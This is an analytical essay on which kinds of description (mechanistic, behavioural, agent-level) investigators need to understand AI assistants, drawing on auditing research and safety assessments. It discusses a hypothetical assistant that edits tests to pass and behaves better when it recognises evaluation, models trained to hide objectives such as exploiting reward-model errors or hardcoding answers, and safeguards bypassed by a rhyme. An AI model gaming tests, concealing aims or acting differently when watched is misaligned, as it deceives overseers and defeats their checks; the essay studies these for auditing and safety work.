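Suppose two assistants have the same behavioural and agent-level descriptions but work differently inside, and the right answer to some question is different for each. The descriptions they share can't show which answer is right for which assistant, so the question requires a mechanistic description. If no such pair is possible, the behavioural and agent-level descriptions determine the answer, and the mechanistic description adds nothing to it. A question needs all three descriptions only if, for each one, there could be two assistants that differ in that description alone and have different right answers.

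A question can make the test too easy if its wording already requires one kind of description, as with "What did the assistant want?" for the agent level or "Which neurons were active?" for the mechanistic level. A question such as "Will the shipping assistant spoil a correct test next month?" is fairer.

Two systems can differ only in mechanism. A pocket calculator and a small neural network can both add modulo 59, and a user can treat both as trying to give the right sum. But the user can't tell from their answers or their supposed aim which of them would keep working after losing some of its parts.

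Such a pair is harder to find for a question about ordinary use. Two assistants could behave identically on every prompt anyone has tried, even though one of them would delete files if a prompt contained a certain phrase. Testers who haven't found the phrase can't tell the assistants apart, but a complete behavioural description would include its effect. Nobody will ever have that description, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A mechanistic description can therefore be necessary for people who have only a sample of the behaviour.

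GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, although the weights were the same and so, presumably, was the aim of solving the puzzles. Someone who knew only the weights and the aim couldn't predict how well the model would do in a company's own software, so they would need a behavioural description as well. But if the mechanistic description also covers the harness, the inputs and the random numbers used for sampling, it determines the outputs, and two runs that share that description can't differ in behaviour.

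The agent-level description is the hardest case, since the two systems must match in internals and behaviour but differ in what they believe or want. One attempt is to put identical systems in different surroundings. Suppose two companies run exact copies of the shipping assistant, and each copy replaces 12.40 with 11.90 in a test. The first company charges 12.40, so its copy has broken a correct test, while the second charges 11.90, so its copy has fixed an incorrect one. Anyone could check each edit against the company's price list without attributing any belief to the assistant, although one could also say that the first copy has a false belief about its company's charges and the second a true one.

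Two models with identical weights could also have different training histories. On one view of representation, training gives features their function, so the same weights could represent different things in each model. The models would still do the same thing in every situation, so the difference couldn't affect any prediction. It might affect whether one of them counts as mistaken, or as an agent at all, but only for someone who already accepts that view.

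The argument that all three descriptions are needed therefore fails for an investigator without limits, because she could work out everything the deployed system will do from a complete mechanistic description of it and its surroundings.

### Investigators with limits

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson points out that whether a network is a black box depends on what one wants to know, since people who can read every parameter still feel that they have more to learn. Thompson also observes that scientists may come to understand a theory they find unintelligible today as they develop new tools. So a description that is necessary only because people can't manage without it may no longer be needed in ten years.

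When investigators have limits, it is easier to construct a pair of assistants that differ in their agent-level descriptions. Suppose one shipping assistant edits tests in 3.8% of runs, whatever it takes the situation to be. The other is the invented assistant that behaves better when it recognises an evaluation, and it edits tests in 3.8% of runs on the benchmark and 18.2% at the shipping company.

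A tester who has only the benchmark rates would treat the two assistants alike. Knowing that task badness rises before an edit in both wouldn't help her distinguish them. If she suspects that one of them behaves better when it believes it is being tested, she knows to try making the tasks more realistic, or looking for the belief in the activations and inhibiting it.

Once she has run the right experiment, she can report the result as a change in the rate of edits and drop the word "belief". She could also have found the experiment by trying every feature in a sparse dictionary, but the dictionary that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, so at one minute each this would take about four years. She needs the agent-level description mainly to choose which experiments to run.

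### Auditing for hidden objectives

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested what investigators need in practice. To give a model a hidden objective, they first taught it about errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other errors that it had only read about. This is a good reason to speak of an objective, because a list of the habits they had rewarded would not have predicted the new ones.

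Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. This doesn't show that auditors need a mechanistic description, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. They could find documents about reward models by searching the data, without reading any activations. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers would have needed a team with the weights but no data and another with the data but no weights.

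*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second game, in which people limited to prompting could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such games need new human auditors each time, because people can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. It was given 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was writing the expected answers into the code for impossible programming problems, which is close to what the shipping assistant did.

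Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each was then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
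| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were purely behavioural. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and they slightly lowered the rate on models with the stronger training. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, so the auditor followed false leads.

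One case shows how the two kinds of evidence can substitute for each other. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of them, the auditor discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 of 16 when it could also see the active features, and in 15 of 16 with the best prompting tool.

In the model that wrote expected answers into its code, the features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems. These formats were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and usually missed it. To find the behaviour from the features, the auditor would have had to guess what the model might be doing with those formats.

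The benchmark is good evidence that auditors can often find a hidden behaviour without a mechanistic description. It doesn't show whether activations would add anything to the best prompting tools, because the auditor never had both. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. The researchers worded some of the answers as wants, such as secretly wanting the user to become attached, which is part of why finding them requires an agent-level description.

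### The case for several kinds of explanation

Pluralists often argue from the different things people want to do with an explanation. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that a useful explanation identifies a cause that the person asking could change, and distinguishes four types:

- Diagnostic explanations expose the mechanism inside a model.
- Explications make its output understandable to people.
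- Expectation explanations give stable generalisations about it.
- Role explanations justify its use in a particular social setting.

Yao holds that none of these types of explanation can be reduced to another, though they may depend on one another. This convincingly describes what different people need, since a developer repairing the shipping assistant and a manager deciding whether to use it are asking different questions. But if each question requires only one type of explanation, then different types serve different questions, and no single question requires them all.

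*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies explanations by their level of organisation, their mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they generalise. The period matters here because the mechanistic, behavioural and agent-level descriptions all concern a model as it is now. None of them explains why training produced a model that edits tests. Its developers might have rewarded it for passing tests without checking how it did so. So even if all three descriptions are useful, they may not be enough.

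A more direct argument for combining evidence comes from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook that distinguishes three levels of evidence for claims about a model's cognition. They illustrate the levels with a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away:

1. At the behavioural level, researchers ask the model where Maxi will look.
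2. At the representational level, they check whether they can read Maxi's belief from the activations separately from the chocolate's real location.
3. At the mechanistic level, they change the encoded belief from blue to green and see whether the model now says that he will look in the green cupboard.

Van Duijn and colleagues rank the third kind of evidence as the strongest but say it is scarce, partly because it requires access to the weights. They still want researchers to integrate all three kinds. A model may answer correctly because it has memorised the test, and it may encode information it never uses.

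Their best example is a small network that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. A later team found that the position was easy to read if they labelled each square "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

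Two of these levels of evidence, the representational and the mechanistic, belong to the mechanistic description, so the levels don't match the three descriptions one to one. The claim that the Othello network keeps track of the board is closer to an agent-level description, and the evidence for it is the network's behaviour and activations. All three descriptions are therefore part of one inference, but predicting moves doesn't require the agent-level claim, since the encoded board would be enough.

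*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* likewise argues that prompting and mechanistic interpretability complement each other. For systems that use tools and act over many steps, van Duijn and colleagues find that representational and mechanistic evidence is mostly missing. The work on task badness in Qwen is a start, but researchers can rarely combine the levels of description for an assistant like the one in the shipping case.

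### A physics of learning

Other researchers hope that a single theory will eventually explain much of what these descriptions cover. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging, and they suggest calling it learning mechanics. They think the main obstacle is complexity, not missing information, because developers know a network's rules and can record every weight.

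One of their examples concerns the size of the steps a network takes during training. Each step changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors, and the learning rate η controls how large the step is. In the simplest case there is one weight, x, and the loss is ½ax², where a is the sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves. Each step then gives

new x = (1 − ηa) × old x

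If η is 0.1 and a is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x moves towards zero, where the loss is lowest. If a is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x moves further from zero. The boundary is a = 2/η, which is 20 here.

When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can now explain in some detail why it stays near that value, and their predictions closely match experiments, but they don't yet have a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

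Scaling laws are at an earlier stage. The loss falls predictably as developers add computation, data or weights, but no theory can reliably give the rate in advance. If learning mechanics eventually could, it would derive an important behavioural regularity from the rules of training, and so reduce part of the behavioural description to those rules.

Simon and colleagues do not expect one theory to describe everything. They want learning mechanics to predict coarse statistics and to support mechanistic interpretability, much as physics supports biology. Their proposal would leave the agent-level description largely unchanged, since it does not cover what an assistant was trying to do.

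The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* also favours the methods of physics and expresses hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. A reader objected that a variable averaged over millions of parameters would miss the failures that matter most for safety, since a one-sentence rhyme can sometimes get past a model's safeguards. This is a strong objection to relying on such a theory for safety. For example, if an assistant deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 runs, its average success rate falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The objection is weaker against the theory itself, because thermodynamics is useful even though it doesn't track individual molecules.

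### Do models converge?

A single theory would be easier to find if all capable models represented the world in much the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. If this is right, a bridge law that links activations to beliefs in one model might also work in others, and researchers would not have to redo the reduction for each one.

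In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures exaggerate the convergence. Representations with more dimensions can look similar by chance. Researchers also often report only the best match between layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

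To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that a picture of a parcel might be paired with a caption about a horse, and measured how much similarity remained. When they counted only similarity above that level, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared.

After the correction, there was still overlap in which items different models represent as neighbours. If one model represents a parcel as close to an envelope, another often does too. Chance has little effect on this measure. When researchers compare the ten nearest neighbours of each item in a set of 1,001, unrelated models should share only 10/1,000, or 1%, of them on average. But the distances between neighbours did not converge across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in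 scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

The remaining agreement may also reflect people's choices more than reality. Image models learn largely from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people chose to write. Both may represent parcels and envelopes as similar because people photograph and mention them together. A better test of the hypothesis would include models trained on very different data, such as simulations of molecules.

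The cause of the convergence matters less to someone who wants to reuse a bridge law. Even if the convergence reflects only human training data, a mapping could carry over from one model to the next while developers keep training on such data. The larger problem is that models can place the same words near each other without sharing beliefs or goals. Two models could both place "test" near "exam", for example, but only one of them might edit tests.

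### What safety assessments rely on

Developers can't wait for a general theory before deciding whether to release a model. They report their tests in system cards, and some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety conclusions require very little description of the model. If the harness blocks access to the test files, the assistant can't edit them, whatever its activations or aims. An engineer can inspect the harness to check that it blocks access.

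Other conclusions combine two descriptions. In its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. The misbehaviour is a behavioural finding, but the reassurance depends on an agent-level judgement that the model was not trying to hide it.

Anthropic's assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 come closest to using all three. Both consider whether good behaviour in tests depends on the model recognising them. A developer could use evidence of this kind to argue as follows:

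1. The model rarely misbehaves in tests.
2. It often believes that it is being tested.
3. Inhibiting the activations that represent this belief hardly changes its behaviour.
4. It will therefore probably misbehave about as rarely in real use.

The developer needs the first step to get a rate to extend to real use. The second step explains why the inhibited activations are relevant. Without the third, the model might be like the assistant that edits far more tests in real use.

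A reductionist could replace the second step by recording activations in tests and in real use, finding the directions that best distinguish the two, and inhibiting those directions, all without mentioning belief. But real conversations may differ from tests in length or subject, and she would learn nothing about misbehaviour from a direction that tracks length. To choose better directions, she would probably ask what the model believes about its situation. The agent-level description is therefore hard to do without in practice, though nobody has shown that the finished argument requires it.

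The developer could also avoid the argument by releasing the model and counting how often it misbehaves. This requires only a behavioural description, but the answer comes after the model has acted. A shipping company might accept that delay because it can restore a test that its assistant has spoiled, but releasing the model would be a bad way to learn about harm that nobody can undo.
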